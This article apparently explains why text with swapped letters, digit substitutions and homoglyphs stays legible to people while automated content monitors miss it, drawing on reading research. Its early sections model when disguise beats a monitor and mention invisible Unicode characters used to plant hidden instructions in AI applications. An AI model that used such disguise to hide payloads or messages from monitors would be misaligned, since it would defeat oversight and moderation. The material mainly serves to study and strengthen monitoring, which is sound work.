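# Text that people can read and machine monitors miss

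## How people and machines take in written text

Altered text is writing whose form someone has changed without changing its message. The writer may swap letters within a word, replace letters with digits, or use characters from another alphabet. People do this for play, for style, and to get past the automated filters that screen posts, messages and emails for harmful content. Human readers can usually still understand the text, but the filters have often failed to catch it, partly because people see characters as shapes while computers process them as numbers.

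The table below shows the same harmless sentence in plain form, with scrambled letters, with digits in place of letters, and with homoglyphs, which are characters that look alike but that computers store as different numbers.

| Form | What a person sees | What a computer receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | The baker sold seven loaves before noon. | 40 characters, stored in 40 bytes |
| Scrambled letters | The bkaer slod seevn laoves bfeore noon. | The same 40 characters, with five neighbouring pairs in reverse order |
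| Digits for letters | Th3 b4k3r s0ld s3v3n l04v3s b3f0r3 n00n. | 14 of the 33 letters gone, with digits in their place |
| Homoglyphs | Thе bаkеr sоld sеvеn lоаvеs bеfоrе nооn. | 14 Cyrillic letters among the Latin ones, 54 bytes in all |

Most people can read all four rows, and in most fonts the last row looks the same as the first. A program that searches for the string "baker" finds it only in the first row.

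### Characters, shapes and tokens

A computer stores each character as a number called its code point. Almost all current software takes its code points from Unicode, a standard with room for 1,114,112 of them. The Unicode Consortium (2026), which maintains the standard, counted 172,808 encoded characters in its September release. Code points are conventionally written in base 16 after the prefix "U+". The Latin letter a is U+0061, and the Cyrillic letter that looks just like it is U+0430. The difference is deliberate. Under the principles in the Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, letters from different scripts get separate code points even when they match in meaning, sound or appearance.

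The standard leaves the drawn shape, or glyph, of each code point to the font. A font can draw two code points alike, but their stored bytes still differ. UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode text on the web, uses one byte for a basic Latin letter and two for a Cyrillic one, so the last row of the table uses 14 extra bytes.

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) notes that machines can easily tell any two character sequences apart, while people may not notice the difference. It deals with identifiers such as web addresses, where a person may mistake a false address for the real one. With altered text, the machine makes the error, because a simple program treats two spellings that a reader takes for the same word as unrelated strings.

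Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, each of which may be a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. A token covers about four characters of English on average, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Spelling, capitals and even a leading space can change how the text is divided. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) gives the example of "young", which is a single token, while the typo "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg". One wrong character can thus split a familiar unit into unfamiliar pieces, and *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, found that such errors do more harm with tokenizers that favour whole words.

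A language model may still recognize a word that its tokenizer has split. Tokenizers split many correctly spelled words. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) gives the example of "Ostriches", which becomes "O", "str", "ich" and "es", though it also found that models generally perform better when no word in the input is split. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed that language models can also rebuild whole words internally from single-character tokens.

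### Payloads, monitors and legibility

The payload of a message is the part that causes harm once a reader understands it, such as the threat in an abusive post or the false instruction in a fraudulent email. A monitor is an automated system that checks text for content to flag or block. It may be a list of forbidden words, a classifier trained on labelled examples, or a language model given a written policy.

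A monitor makes a false negative when it lets a harmful text through, and a false positive when it flags a harmless one. How a test counts these errors matters a little. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how language models moderate Chinese text with altered characters, counts an unusable answer about a harmful text as a false negative but does not count one about a harmless text as a false positive.

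When a monitor's target is rare, its false alarms can outnumber its correct ones. Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, checked 5,391 Chinese-language reviews of American restaurants by hand and found 19 that used coded language, or 0.35%. A monitor looking for those 19 that wrongly flagged 1% of the other reviews would raise about 54 false alarms and at most 19 correct ones.

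People must also be able to read the altered text. Legibility is how well readers can recover the original words. In *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023) tie it to whether a literate person can decipher the altered words, and say it depends on the context, the likeness to the original, the position of the changes and the reader's background knowledge. Counting changed letters is a poor way to measure legibility. A simple statistical model given only the number of changed letters and how far the new characters were from the old agreed with the researchers' own assessments 56.7% of the time.

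Legibility scores can understate or overstate how well people read a text. Seth and colleagues showed people single words, and a surrounding sentence would have helped, so their scores are a lower bound for words in context. In *SinoGlyphBench*, two annotators working without context named the original Chinese character in 99.13% of 1,144 attempts. That figure may overstate legibility because the researchers had already discarded any substitution they could not undo by eye. It also measures the recovery of characters, which is easier than recovering the meaning of a whole message.

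### Five kinds of altered text

One useful way to sort altered text is by what the reader uses to undo it. Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, build a detailed scheme of this sort for disguised wording on social media. It deliberately ignores the writer's motive and topic, and has 11 classes and 33 sub-classes. A coarser division into five is enough to separate the problems that monitors face:

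- Letter order. The reader puts swapped letters back where they belong, as in "jugde" for "judge". A swap of two letters within a word is a transposition.
- Letter shape. The reader accepts a character because it resembles the right one. Leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits or symbols of similar shape, works this way, and so do homoglyphs. Chinese writers can also pull a character apart: Wan and colleagues found 口乞, literally "mouth" and "beg", standing for 吃, "eat".
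- Layout or picture. The reader takes in an arrangement, such as a word spelled down the first letters of successive lines, a large letter built out of small ones, or text inside an image. Every single character may be ordinary. Emoji that stand for the thing they show fit here too.
- Sound. The reader says the text aloud, or imagines doing so. English has "gr8" for "great". In Chinese, 灰常, "grey often", sounds much like 非常, "very".
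- Shared knowledge. The reader belongs to a group that has given an ordinary expression a second meaning, as when colleagues say "the library" and mean the pub. The spelling is entirely normal.

Firoozfar and colleagues give ciphers their own class, but ciphers fall outside these five because people cannot read them without applying a decoding rule.

Real examples often mix the kinds. Wan and colleagues took their title from a review that contains the English words "Newspaper eat". The Mandarin for "not tasty" is *bu hao chi*, which can sound like *bao chi* when spoken quickly. *Bao chi* could mean "newspaper eat", which the reviewer wrote in English. To decode this, a reader needs to know how Mandarin sounds, have a translation and be somewhat familiar with the trick. The restaurant's owner probably couldn't decode it with only a translation tool.

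How often people disguise their writing varies widely by setting. The figure was 0.35% for restaurant reviews, but *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of abuse in communities devoted to otome games (romance games made mainly for women), found some form of variation in nearly 40% of toxic passages on the Chinese social network Weibo. The bases differ, since the first figure covers all reviews and the second only toxic passages. Substitution by sound or shape made up 5.03% and emoji 1.79%, so most of the variation was of other kinds. Posts with disguised abuse also drew significantly more engagement than openly abusive ones, so a monitor that has trouble reading them misses some of the most visible material.

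### The chance that a message gets through

A disguise that no filter catches is worthless to its writer if no reader understands it. Let *h* be the probability that a reader recovers the message and *d* the probability that the monitor flags it, and suppose that a flagged message goes no further. If the two events are independent, the chance that the message reaches a reader who understands it is

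*h*(1 − *d*).

Altering a text usually lowers both numbers. The writer gains from the fall in *d* and pays for it through the fall in *h*. The figures in this table are illustrative and come from no experiment:

| Case | *h* | *d* | *h*(1 − *d*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain text, strict monitor | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Altered text, strict monitor | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Plain text, lax monitor | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
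| Altered text, lax monitor | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.76 |

Disguising the text more than triples the writer's chance of getting past a strict monitor and being understood, even though a fifth of readers can no longer read it. With a lax monitor, the disguise slightly lowers that chance, although the monitor catches almost none of the disguised text.

The break-even point is easy to find. If everyone understands the plain text and the monitor flags it with probability *d*₀, the altered version does better only when *h*(1 − *d*) is greater than 1 − *d*₀, or

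*d* < 1 − (1 − *d*₀)/*h*.

When *d*₀ is 0.90 and *h* is 0.80, the right-hand side is 0.875, so a drop in detection of just 2.5 percentage points makes up for losing one reader in five. When *d*₀ is 0.20, the right-hand side is zero, so no disguise that loses a fifth of the readers can do better than plain text. A monitor that improves only on plain text therefore makes disguise more attractive, because when fewer plain messages get through, a writer can lose more readers to disguise and still reach more people than with plain text.

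The formula assumes independence, which is convenient but probably not quite true, because some alterations are hard for both people and monitors. In an extreme case, readers perfectly understand half of a set of messages and none of the rest, and the monitor flags all of the understood messages and no others. Then *h* and *d* are each 0.5 and the formula gives 0.25, but the true chance is zero. The formula overstates the danger whenever the messages that are easier for people to understand are also easier for the monitor to detect.

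The value of *h* also depends on the audience. "Newspaper eat" has a high *h* among some Mandarin speakers and an *h* near zero among everyone else. A low *h*(1 − *d*) does not by itself show that a monitor is good, because a system that flags everything brings the product down to zero. Any value of *d* therefore needs to be reported with a false-positive rate.

### Reading, recovery and judgement

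A monitor can miss altered text by failing at any of three steps. It has to read the characters ("b4k3r"), recover the intended wording ("baker"), and judge whether the message breaks a rule. A plain word list does little to recover the wording because it only compares strings, so it misses "b4k3r" if the list contains only "baker". A language model may recover the wording perfectly and still misjudge the message, as it might have misjudged the plain version.

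Wang and colleagues turned these steps into a test. They had each model write out the text as it appeared, then the message it thought the writer intended, and then a verdict. They sorted the responses by the first step that differed from the reference answer, and found differences at all three steps. The sorting depends on the cut-offs chosen for how closely two strings must match, and it shows where an error appears in the model's output but not what happened inside the model.

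The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Normalisation, which converts altered characters or spellings to a standard form before the monitor reads them, can help with reading and sometimes with recovery. It does not help when the monitor's judgement is at fault. It also does not help with disguise by shared knowledge, because the characters are already standard and the only difficulty is recovery.

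A monitor can also make the opposite mistake and treat odd-looking writing as a sign of wrongdoing. Wang and colleagues warn against this because dialect spellings, mixed scripts, playful typography and typing errors all look irregular but are not harmful in themselves.

### Payloads for people and payloads for machines

Some payloads are meant for a machine, such as hidden instructions that a language model may follow when it processes a document. These can work even if a person looking at the page sees nothing. The Unicode Consortium's announcement of version 18.0 of its standard pointed to research in which sequences of invisible characters were used to attack AI applications. The characters were variation selectors, which normally tell software which form of the preceding character to draw. The defence is simple, at least in principle, because a monitor can remove or expose whatever a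 human reader cannot see.

A payload for a person allows no such shortcut, but the writer has to leave enough on the screen for the reader to recover the message. A monitor that used the same evidence equally well would recover it too. When the writer alters letter order, letter shape or layout, the reader needs little beyond the message itself and an ordinary knowledge of the language. When the writer relies on sound, the reader also needs to know pronunciation. When the writer relies on shared knowledge, part of the evidence is what the group already knows, and a monitor that reads every character correctly may still lack it.

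## How people read words with scrambled letters

The oldest known experiments on scrambled words come from Rawlinson's 1976 doctoral thesis at the University of Nottingham, *The Significance of Letter Position in Word Recognition*, which reports 16 experiments on adults and children. Some people read passages in which the first two and last two letters of each word stayed in place and the letters between them were in random order. Others read passages with an x in place of each inner letter. A reader who uses only a word's length, beginning and ending should read both kinds of passage equally well.

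Rawlinson concluded that readers use the inner letters of a word but identify them largely regardless of their position. Readers can recognise a word if enough of the right letters are present, even in the wrong places. Units larger than the letter seemed to matter only at the beginnings and endings of words. Rawlinson tried to publish the main findings, but reviewers rejected the papers. Rawlinson returned to the work in a 1999 letter to *New Scientist*, recalling one fast reader who had noticed only four or five errors in a page of muddled text.

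### The email of 2003

In September 2003 a widely shared email claimed that "it deosn't mttaer in waht oredr the ltteers in a wrod are", as long as the first and last letters are in place. It said this was because people read each word as a whole, and it credited the discovery to Cambridge University. A journalist asked the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, a research institute in Cambridge with a large group working on language, where the finding came from. Nobody there had heard of it, and it was eventually traced to Rawlinson in Nottingham. The email still circulates, and *Sramcbled wrods*, by Stollznow, a linguist at the University of Colorado Boulder, corrected it again in 2026.

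The email was right that moving a word's inner letters disrupts reading less than moving its outer ones, and that people often don't notice. Many readers probably also miss that two of its words can't be unscrambled into the intended ones. "Rscheearch" has an extra c and h for "research", and "iprmoetnt" has an e where "important" has an a.

It was wrong to say that the order of the inner letters doesn't matter. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit applied the email's rule to a sentence from the BBC News and got "Big ccunoil tax ineesacrs tihs yaer hvae seezueqd the inmcoes of mnay pneosenirs". Most people will find this much harder than the email, although every first and last letter is in place. (The pensioners' incomes have been squeezed by council tax.) The email's own text has several features that make it easy:

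- Short words hardly change. A word of two or three letters has no inner letters to swap, and a four-letter word has only two. In the email's sentence about "a toatl mses", 8 of the 15 words are intact.
- The intact words are mostly function words such as "the", "and" and "you", so the grammar survives and helps the reader guess what comes next.
- Most letters move only a short way. "Porbelm" is easier than "pborlem".
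- No scrambled word happens to spell another word, as "salt" does when it becomes "slat".
- Many of the scrambles roughly keep the sound of the word. "Toatl" is easier than "ttaol".
- The content is predictable.

Two researchers at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit later broke several of these conditions at once in *The 'Cambridge email'*, a page on the subject, by writing "Arcdocnig to racreesh at Cragdimbe Utinsivery". The phrase still follows the rule, since each word keeps its first and last letters, but they doubted that an email beginning this way would have been as successful.

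Some scrambled words have more than one solution. A correspondent sent the unit the sentence "The sprehas had ponits and patles", which could be read as "The sherpas had pitons and plates", "The shapers had points and pleats", or "The seraphs had pintos and petals". Only wider context could show which was meant, so a reader can fail to recover a message even when every letter is visible.

The claim that people read words as wholes is also poorly supported. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit describes an experiment in which Dennis Pelli and colleagues showed people words and single letters in very faint print. If people recognised words as wholes, longer words should have been easier to make out, because they contain more information. Instead, how well people read the words depended entirely on how well they could identify the individual letters. Stollznow gives more weight to a word's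 overall shape, and points out that text in alternating capitals is hard to read. This is weak evidence that people read scrambled words as wholes, because moving a tall letter or one with a tail also changes the word's outline.

### What a swap costs

The email prompted a study, *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres* (Rayner, White and colleagues, 2006), in which 30 students at the University of Durham read 80 sentences while a device tracked their eyes. Some sentences were normal. In the others, the researchers swapped two neighbouring letters in every content word longer than four letters, which came to about 40% of all the words. The swapped letters were inside the word, at its end or at its beginning.

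| Text | Example | Words per minute | Loss of speed | Fixations per sentence | Share of backward movements | Mean fixation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | problem | 255 | | 10.4 | 15.0% | 236 ms |
| Inner letters swapped | probelm | 227 | 11% | 11.4 | 17.6% | 244 ms |
| Final letters swapped | problme | 189 | 26% | 12.6 | 17.5% | 246 ms |
| Initial letters swapped | rpoblem | 163 | 36% | 13.0 | 21.5% | 259 ms |

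Readers take in text during fixations, which are pauses of the eye on one spot. The accepted manuscript gives the first loss in reading speed as 12%, but a fall from 255 to 227 words per minute is 11%, the figure the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit gives when it cites the published article. (The time spent per word does rise by 12%.) When inner letters were swapped, it made no difference whether they were near the start of the word, as in "slove", or near the end, as in "probelm".

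These losses look modest partly because most of the words were intact. Readers spent about 235 milliseconds per word on normal text and 264 on text with inner swaps. If the whole delay fell on the altered 40%, each altered word took roughly 70 milliseconds longer to read. The same calculation gives about 205 milliseconds for a final swap and 330 for an initial one. If every word were altered, these delays would reduce reading speed to around 195 words a minute with inner swaps and 105 with initial ones. These are rough estimates, and Rayner and colleagues thought that altering all the words would make the delays longer.

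The readers answered questions about the sentences with high accuracy, though half of them said they had not understood a few words. A sentence is often still clear when one word in it is unread. A writer who wants to get a message past a monitor mainly needs people to understand it. Slower readers can still do so, which means that *h*, the probability of recovering the message, can stay close to 1 while reading speed falls by a third. The slowdown may matter for other reasons, for example if people scroll past a post that takes effort.

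Warrington, McGowan and colleagues (2019) tested understanding more directly in *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading*. They adapted 80 sentences from an earlier study, altering an average of 4.1 of the 10.7 words in each, and showed them to 40 people, who answered comprehension questions with an average accuracy of 94%. Afterwards the participants went through the sentences again on paper and circled any word they did not understand. Thirty-one circled no words with swapped letters, and nobody circled more than two. They were willing to mark words they did not understand, since they circled nine out of ten random strings such as "eoynam". This result is better than the one from Durham, but the readers had already seen the sentences once, and the instructions had told them that letters might be mixed up and that they could probably guess most of the words.

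The order of difficulty was the same as before. Swapping letters at the end of a word added about 0.4 seconds per sentence compared with swapping inner letters, and swapping letters at the start added nearly half a second more. One likely reason is crowding, the difficulty of identifying a shape with other shapes close on both sides. The outer letters of a word are less crowded because they have a space on one side. Warrington and colleagues recount an experiment in which Johnson and Eisler filled those spaces with # signs. The last letter then lost its advantage over the inner letters, but the first letter kept it. So the first letter seems to help readers in another way too, perhaps by narrowing down which words they consider.

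The effect of a swap also depends on the word's structure. Other work that Rayner and colleagues cite found that swapping letters across the boundary between two meaningful parts of a word makes it harder to read than swapping letters within one part. For example, "susnhine", which mixes up "sun" and "shine", is harder than "sunhsine". Swapping letters disrupts reading much less than replacing them, as the next section discusses.

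### The transposed-letter effect

People reading whole sentences can guess words from context, so psychologists study how the eye and brain handle a scrambled word by showing words one at a time. In a lexical decision task, participants see a string of letters and press one key if it is a word and another if it is not. People find it harder to reject "jugde" than "jupte". Both differ from "judge" in two positions, but "jugde" has the right letters in the wrong order. This is the transposed-letter effect, in which swapping two letters leaves a string more like the original word than replacing them does.

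The swapped letters don't have to be next to each other. "Cholocate", which swaps two letters of "chocolate", is more easily mistaken for it than "chotonate", which replaces the same two letters. Baciero, Gomez and colleagues (2022), in *Raeding with the fingres*, cite an experiment in Spanish in which such swaps raised the error rate by 18.3 percentage points and slowed correct answers by 117.5 milliseconds, compared with replacements.

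Masked priming tests the same thing without the participant consciously seeing the scrambled word. A string called the prime appears for about 50 milliseconds, then a mask such as a row of # signs hides it, and the participant responds to a normal word. The prime can still speed up or slow down the response. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit describes work by Perea and Lupker in which people recognised "USHER" faster after "uhser" than after "ushre", so here too an inner swap disrupts recognition less than one at the end. "Jugde" even speeds up the response to "COURT", so the scrambled form evidently activates the meaning of "judge" within about 50 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to solve an anagram.

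A swapped form's resemblance to a real word hinders readers in lexical decision, because the right answer is "no", but helps them in priming. Both results show that the reader's brain treats the swapped form as a near match for the real word.

### Models of letter order

The transposed-letter effect ruled out a simple and once influential type of model, in which the reader checks each letter against a fixed slot. "Judge" has J in slot 1, U in slot 2 and so on. "Jugde" and "jupte" each match in three of the five slots, so such a model treats them as equally similar to "judge". Several kinds of model do better, each with a different account of what the brain stores.

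In the overlap model, each letter counts mainly towards its own position and a little towards the positions next to it, because the visual system registers letter positions imprecisely. Spatial coding represents a word as a pattern of activity across letters, and in one version the activity falls from left to right. Open-bigram models break a word into ordered pairs of letters, which need not be adjacent. "Judge" has ten: JU, JD, JG, JE, UD, UG, UE, DG, DE and GE.

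The next table applies simple versions of these ideas to the two strings. In the overlap version, a letter counts 0.6 in its own position and 0.2 in a neighbouring one. In the spatial coding version, activity falls in steps from 5 to 1. Both sets of numbers are only for illustration.

| Model | "jugde" against "judge" | "jupte" against "judge" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed slots | 3 of 5 slots match | 3 of 5 slots match |
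| Overlap | 2.2 out of a possible 3.0 | 1.8 out of 3.0 |
| Spatial coding | 2 letters off by one step each | 2 letters missing, 2 foreign letters present |
| Open bigrams | 9 of 10 pairs match | 3 of 10 pairs match |

All but the first explain the basic effect, so researchers now argue about finer predictions. The simple open-bigram model handles word beginnings poorly. Swapping any two neighbouring letters reverses exactly one pair, so the model treats "rpoblem" and "probelm" as equally close to "problem", but readers find them very different. One version, called SERIOL, gives more weight to pairs of close letters and lets crowding weaken the inner ones. The original form of spatial coding may have had the opposite fault, since Warrington and colleagues note that its falling activity could make inner letters more important than final ones. Later versions can give the outer letters extra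 weight. These changes improve the models' fit but also make the models harder to tell apart.

A more basic disagreement is about where the flexibility comes from. If it comes from uncertainty about position, as in the overlap model, it should apply to any row of familiar shapes. If people instead acquire it by learning to read, it should be specific to letters, or at least stronger for them. Massol, Duñabeitia and colleagues (2013) tested this with 32 people in *Evidence for Letter-Specific Position Coding Mechanisms*. Participants saw a string of six characters for 0.3 seconds, then a second string, and had to say whether the two were the same. The strings consisted of consonants, digits or symbols. When the strings differed, the second one either swapped two of the first one's characters or replaced them.

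People wrongly called two strings identical 52% of the time when adjacent letters were swapped, compared with 20% when two letters were replaced. This gap of 33 percentage points shrank to 22 for digits and 16 for symbols. Since there was a gap even for symbols, which nobody reads as words, people are uncertain about the position of characters in general, but something about letters adds to that uncertainty.

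The distance between the swapped characters also mattered. For letters, the gap fell steadily, from 33 points for neighbours to 14 with one letter between them and 8 with two. For digits and symbols, it dropped once, between neighbours and non-neighbours, and then stayed roughly flat. Open bigrams would produce roughly the pattern seen for letters. A string of six letters has 15 ordered pairs, and replacing two inner letters leaves 6 of them. Swapping neighbours leaves 14, swapping across one letter leaves 12, and swapping across two leaves 10, so the advantage over replacing shrinks from 8 pairs to 6 to 4. The measured gap shrank more steeply, as one would expect if readers were also uncertain about letter positions.

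Readers seem to overlook swapped letters partly because of their experience with particular letter pairs. In *A Letter is a Letter and its Co-Occurrences*, Fernández-López and Perea (2023) showed 36 students strings in an invented script for about nine minutes. Four pairs of characters recurred often, always in the same place. In a matching task afterwards, the students overlooked a swap more often when it reversed one of these familiar pairs. This may help explain why "mohter" passes so easily for "mother". The two share 14 of their 15 open bigrams, but "th" is also common in English and "ht" is rare, so a reader is inclined to see the usual order. An earlier experiment by the same group trained people to read and write a new script over six sessions and found no growth in the effect, but it had not controlled which pairs they saw.

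Norris and Kinoshita (2012) instead ask when a reader has seen enough of a word. In their model, information about the word arrives gradually and with errors, and a fast reader stops as soon as the evidence is good enough. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, where Norris worked on the model, gives the example of a reader who is sure of the letters R, E, A and D but not of their order. The reader can stop there, because "read" is a word and "raed" is not. "Slat" is a worse scramble because only the order of its letters distinguishes it from "salt". Given the text of the 2003 email, the model produces the correct English, and it can also identify "raed" as a nonword. The unit says the model simulates a wider range of data than any other, though it is the unit's own model. Reading scrambled text is inference from imperfect evidence, which doesn't require a human eye, so machine monitors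 could do it too. Long before there were language models, someone sent the unit a program that unscrambled words much better than people do.

### Adding up letters

All of these models include explicit assumptions about letter position. In *A compositional neural code in high-level visual cortex*, Agrawal, Hari and Arun (2020) tried to build a model using only the shapes of single letters, without those assumptions or letter pairs.

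They began with a search task. Sixteen people looked for one odd character among 15 copies of another, for example a T among Ns. The longer this takes, the more alike the two must look, so the researchers used one divided by the search time as the distance between them. From these distances they constructed ten artificial neurons, each responding more strongly to some letters than to others. The response of a neuron to a pair of letters is then a weighted sum of its responses to each letter alone:

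response to AB = *w*₁·A + *w*₂·B.

Here A and B stand for the neuron's responses to the single letters, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ for the weights of the first and second place. Suppose that a neuron gives 10 for A and 4 for B. With equal weights of 0.5, AB gives 5 + 2 = 7 and BA gives 2 + 5 = 7, and the neuron cannot tell them apart. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, AB gives 6 + 1.6 = 7.6, while BA gives 2.4 + 4 = 6.4. In general

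AB − BA = (*w*₁ − *w*₂)(A − B),

so the order of the letters shows up only if the weights differ. Replacing a letter is another matter. If A gives way to a letter C with a response of 1, the sum falls from 7.6 to 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. The change is *w*₁(A − C), which depends on the whole weight and not on a small difference between two weights. The transposed-letter effect thus comes out of the arithmetic, without a separate mechanism to produce it.

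To see whether people behave like this, Agrawal and colleagues had eight participants search for one two-letter string among copies of another. The 49 strings made 1,176 possible pairs. The model had only two adjustable weights for each of its ten neurons, but its distances correlated with the observed ones at *r* = 0.85, compared with a consistency of 0.90 in the data itself. Each neuron's two fitted weights differed by 0.07 on average. That difference is small, as expected if swaps are hard to see, but it was more than twice the difference the researchers got from shuffled data.

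The model's fit was no worse for common letter pairs such as TH than for rare ones. If readers had special detectors for common pairs, a model without such detectors should have made larger errors on them. This is evidence against open bigrams at the level of vision, but the researchers accept that detectors for letter combinations may exist at a later stage.

The next test was a lexical decision task, which is closer to reading. Sixteen people judged whether each of 450 words and 450 non-words was a real word. "PENICL" should be slow to reject because it looks so much like "PENCIL", and "EPNCIL" should be quicker. The model's distances correlated with the response times for non-words at *r* = 0.70, against a data consistency of 0.84. A standard count of the edits needed to turn one string into another correlated at only 0.36. However, the researchers had refitted the model's weights for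 this comparison. With weights kept from a search experiment, the correlation was 0.39, so the claim that looking and reading use the same code is less secure than the 0.70 suggests. The model still did better than counting edits, which fits the finding of Seth and colleagues that the number of changed letters is a poor guide to legibility.

Brain scans of 17 people gave some support. In the lateral occipital region, which responds to the shapes of objects, differences in activity between strings weakly matched the differences people perceived (*r* = 0.16). Activity in the visual word form area, which responds to written words, was higher when people took longer to decide. The researchers suggest that the first region represents the string and the second compares it with known words.

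These results are in some tension with those of Massol and colleagues. In another of the search experiments, people distinguished AB from BA faster when the letters were upright than when they were upside down, while AA and BB were equally easy to tell apart either way. Familiarity therefore seemed to make readers more sensitive to order. In the matching task, people missed more swaps among letters than among symbols, so familiarity seemed to make them less sensitive. The tasks are quite different, since one leaves both strings on the screen and the other relies on a brief memory of the first. It's also possible, though neither experiment can settle it, that learning to read both sharpens vision for letters and adds a looser code for whole words.

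### Other readers and other scripts

Most of the evidence comes from young adults reading European languages. Warrington and colleagues found that older people also mostly cope well with swapped letters, even though they see fine detail less well and suffer more from crowding. Half of the 40 participants were 65 or older, and they understood the altered sentences as well as the young did. They read more slowly in general, and swaps at the beginnings of words slowed them by about half a second more per sentence than they slowed the young. They spent that extra time rereading. In a second experiment with 40 new people, each altered word changed to its correct spelling as soon as the reader's eyes had passed it, and the difference between the age groups disappeared. The first look at a scrambled word therefore seems to work in much the same way for young and older readers.

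Children show the ability early, in Chinese as well as in alphabetic scripts. In *Exploring the Character Transposition Effect and Locus in Chinese Word Recognition*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked 56 Chinese second-graders, with an average age just under eight, to decide whether strings of characters were words. Reversing the two characters of 西瓜, "watermelon", produces 瓜西, which is not a word. The children took about 51 milliseconds longer to reject such reversals than to reject control strings like 已心, and made more mistakes. This comparison is less strict than the one between "jugde" and "jupte", because 已心 shares no characters with 西瓜, while "jupte" keeps three of the five letters of "judge". Chinese characters also have their own meanings, so a child who hesitates over 瓜西 may be responding to the meaning of 瓜, "melon", rather than perceiving the order of the characters imprecisely.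 Adults show similar effects in masked priming, and Korean readers show them when two syllables in the middle of a word are swapped.

Braille lets researchers test whether the transposed-letter effect depends on vision. A braille reader's finger meets the letters one after another, so there should be much less doubt about their order. An early experiment found no effect in braille for swaps of non-adjacent letters, even with the same strings that had given sighted readers trouble. This seemed to be good evidence that the effect is visual. Baciero and colleagues then tested swaps of adjacent letters on 12 fluent braille readers, who correctly rejected 97.7% of strings with replaced letters but only 83.9% of those with swapped letters. They also responded more slowly to strings with swapped letters (3,231 versus 3,117 milliseconds), but response times varied too much for this difference to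 be conclusive.

So the effect exists in touch, but over a narrower range. The same is true of hearing. Listeners confuse "sadrine" with "sardine", where neighbouring sounds are swapped, but not "sarafi" with "safari", where the swapped sounds are further apart. People seem to be somewhat unsure of order in any sequence, and vision seems to extend this uncertainty further because it takes in many letters at once. Twelve readers is a small group, but a difference of nearly 14 percentage points is hard to dismiss. In whole sentences, swapped letters hampered braille readers much more than sighted readers, though braille readers still understood the sentences reasonably well.

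Hebrew is the clearest exception. In *Cambridge University versus Hebrew University*, Velan and Frost (2007) showed people who knew both Hebrew and English sentences one word at a time, in quick succession, and asked them to repeat what they had read. Swapped letters made reading much harder in Hebrew than in English. Because the same people read both languages, the difference is unlikely to come from how precisely they saw the letters' positions.

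The explanation is probably that most Hebrew words are built on a root, typically of three consonants, and many roots contain the same consonants in a different order. Swapping two letters in an English word usually gives a non-word that resembles just one real word, with exceptions such as "salt" and "slat", but swapping two root letters in Hebrew can easily give another root. Velan and Frost found signs of this in masked priming in *Letter-transposition effects are not universal*. A prime with the root letters in the wrong order slowed the recognition of words from the original root, whereas a swapped prime in English speeds recognition up. In *Towards a universal model of reading*, Frost (2012) argued from such evidence that tolerance of letter order is not built into the brain, and that readers acquire it in languages where order carries little information. The results for braille, digits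 and symbols suggest that this claim is too strong, since researchers have found some uncertainty about position wherever they have looked for it. However, how much uncertainty a reader can tolerate does depend on the language.

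## How people read digits and look-alike characters as letters

Swapping two letters, as in "probelm", keeps all seven letters of "problem". Replacing letters removes some of them and makes reading much harder. Rayner and Kaiser measured this effect in 1975, and Rayner and colleagues summarise the study in their paper on swapped letters. The table compares the results with the effect of a swap, giving reading time as a multiple of the time for normal text.

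| Place of the change | Letters swapped | Replaced by similar letters | Replaced by dissimilar letters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inside the word | 1.1 (probelm) | 2 (pncblem) | 3 (prkylem) |
| End | 1.3 (problme) | 2 (problnc) | 3 (problky) |
| Beginning | 1.6 (rpoblem) | 2.5 (qroblem) | 4 (fyoblem) |

The times for swaps are converted from the 2006 reading speeds. The comparison is rough because the two experiments may have altered different shares of the words. The examples for word beginnings also differ in how many letters are new, with one in "qroblem" and two in "fyoblem". Still, the mildest replacement slowed readers more than the worst swap.

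Comprehension was also worse in every replacement condition except when similar letters were used inside the word. In that condition, people took twice as long but still understood the text. This kind of replacement is the most useful for disguising a message, because *h* stays high.

### Digits as letters

Rayner and Kaiser replaced letters with other letters, whereas leetspeak mostly uses digits. An online message written in leetspeak once claimed that people can read such text without great effort. Perea, Duñabeitia and Carreiras (2008) tested this idea with masked priming in *R34D1NG W0RD5 W1TH NUMB3R5*. They showed Spanish students who didn't know leetspeak a prime for 50 milliseconds and then a word of six to eight letters, such as MATERIAL. The students had to decide whether it was a word. The altered primes had at least three characters replaced.

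| Prime | Example | First experiment (28 people) | Second experiment (24 people) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The word itself | MATERIAL | 651 ms | 558 ms |
| Similar digits | M4T3R14L | 655 ms | 563 ms |
| Similar symbols | M△T€R!△L | 649 ms | 556 ms |
| Other letters | MOTURUOL | 668 ms | 607 ms |
| Other digits | M6T2R76L | | 599 ms |
| Other symbols | ▫, % and ? among the letters | | 581 ms |

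Seeing M4T3R14L first helped people recognise MATERIAL almost as much as seeing MATERIAL itself, and the differences of 4 and 5 milliseconds were too small to be reliable. Digits that looked like the letters they replaced sped up recognition by 36 milliseconds compared with digits that didn't. Letter-like symbols worked just as well, so the effect comes from the shape of the characters rather than anything special about numbers.

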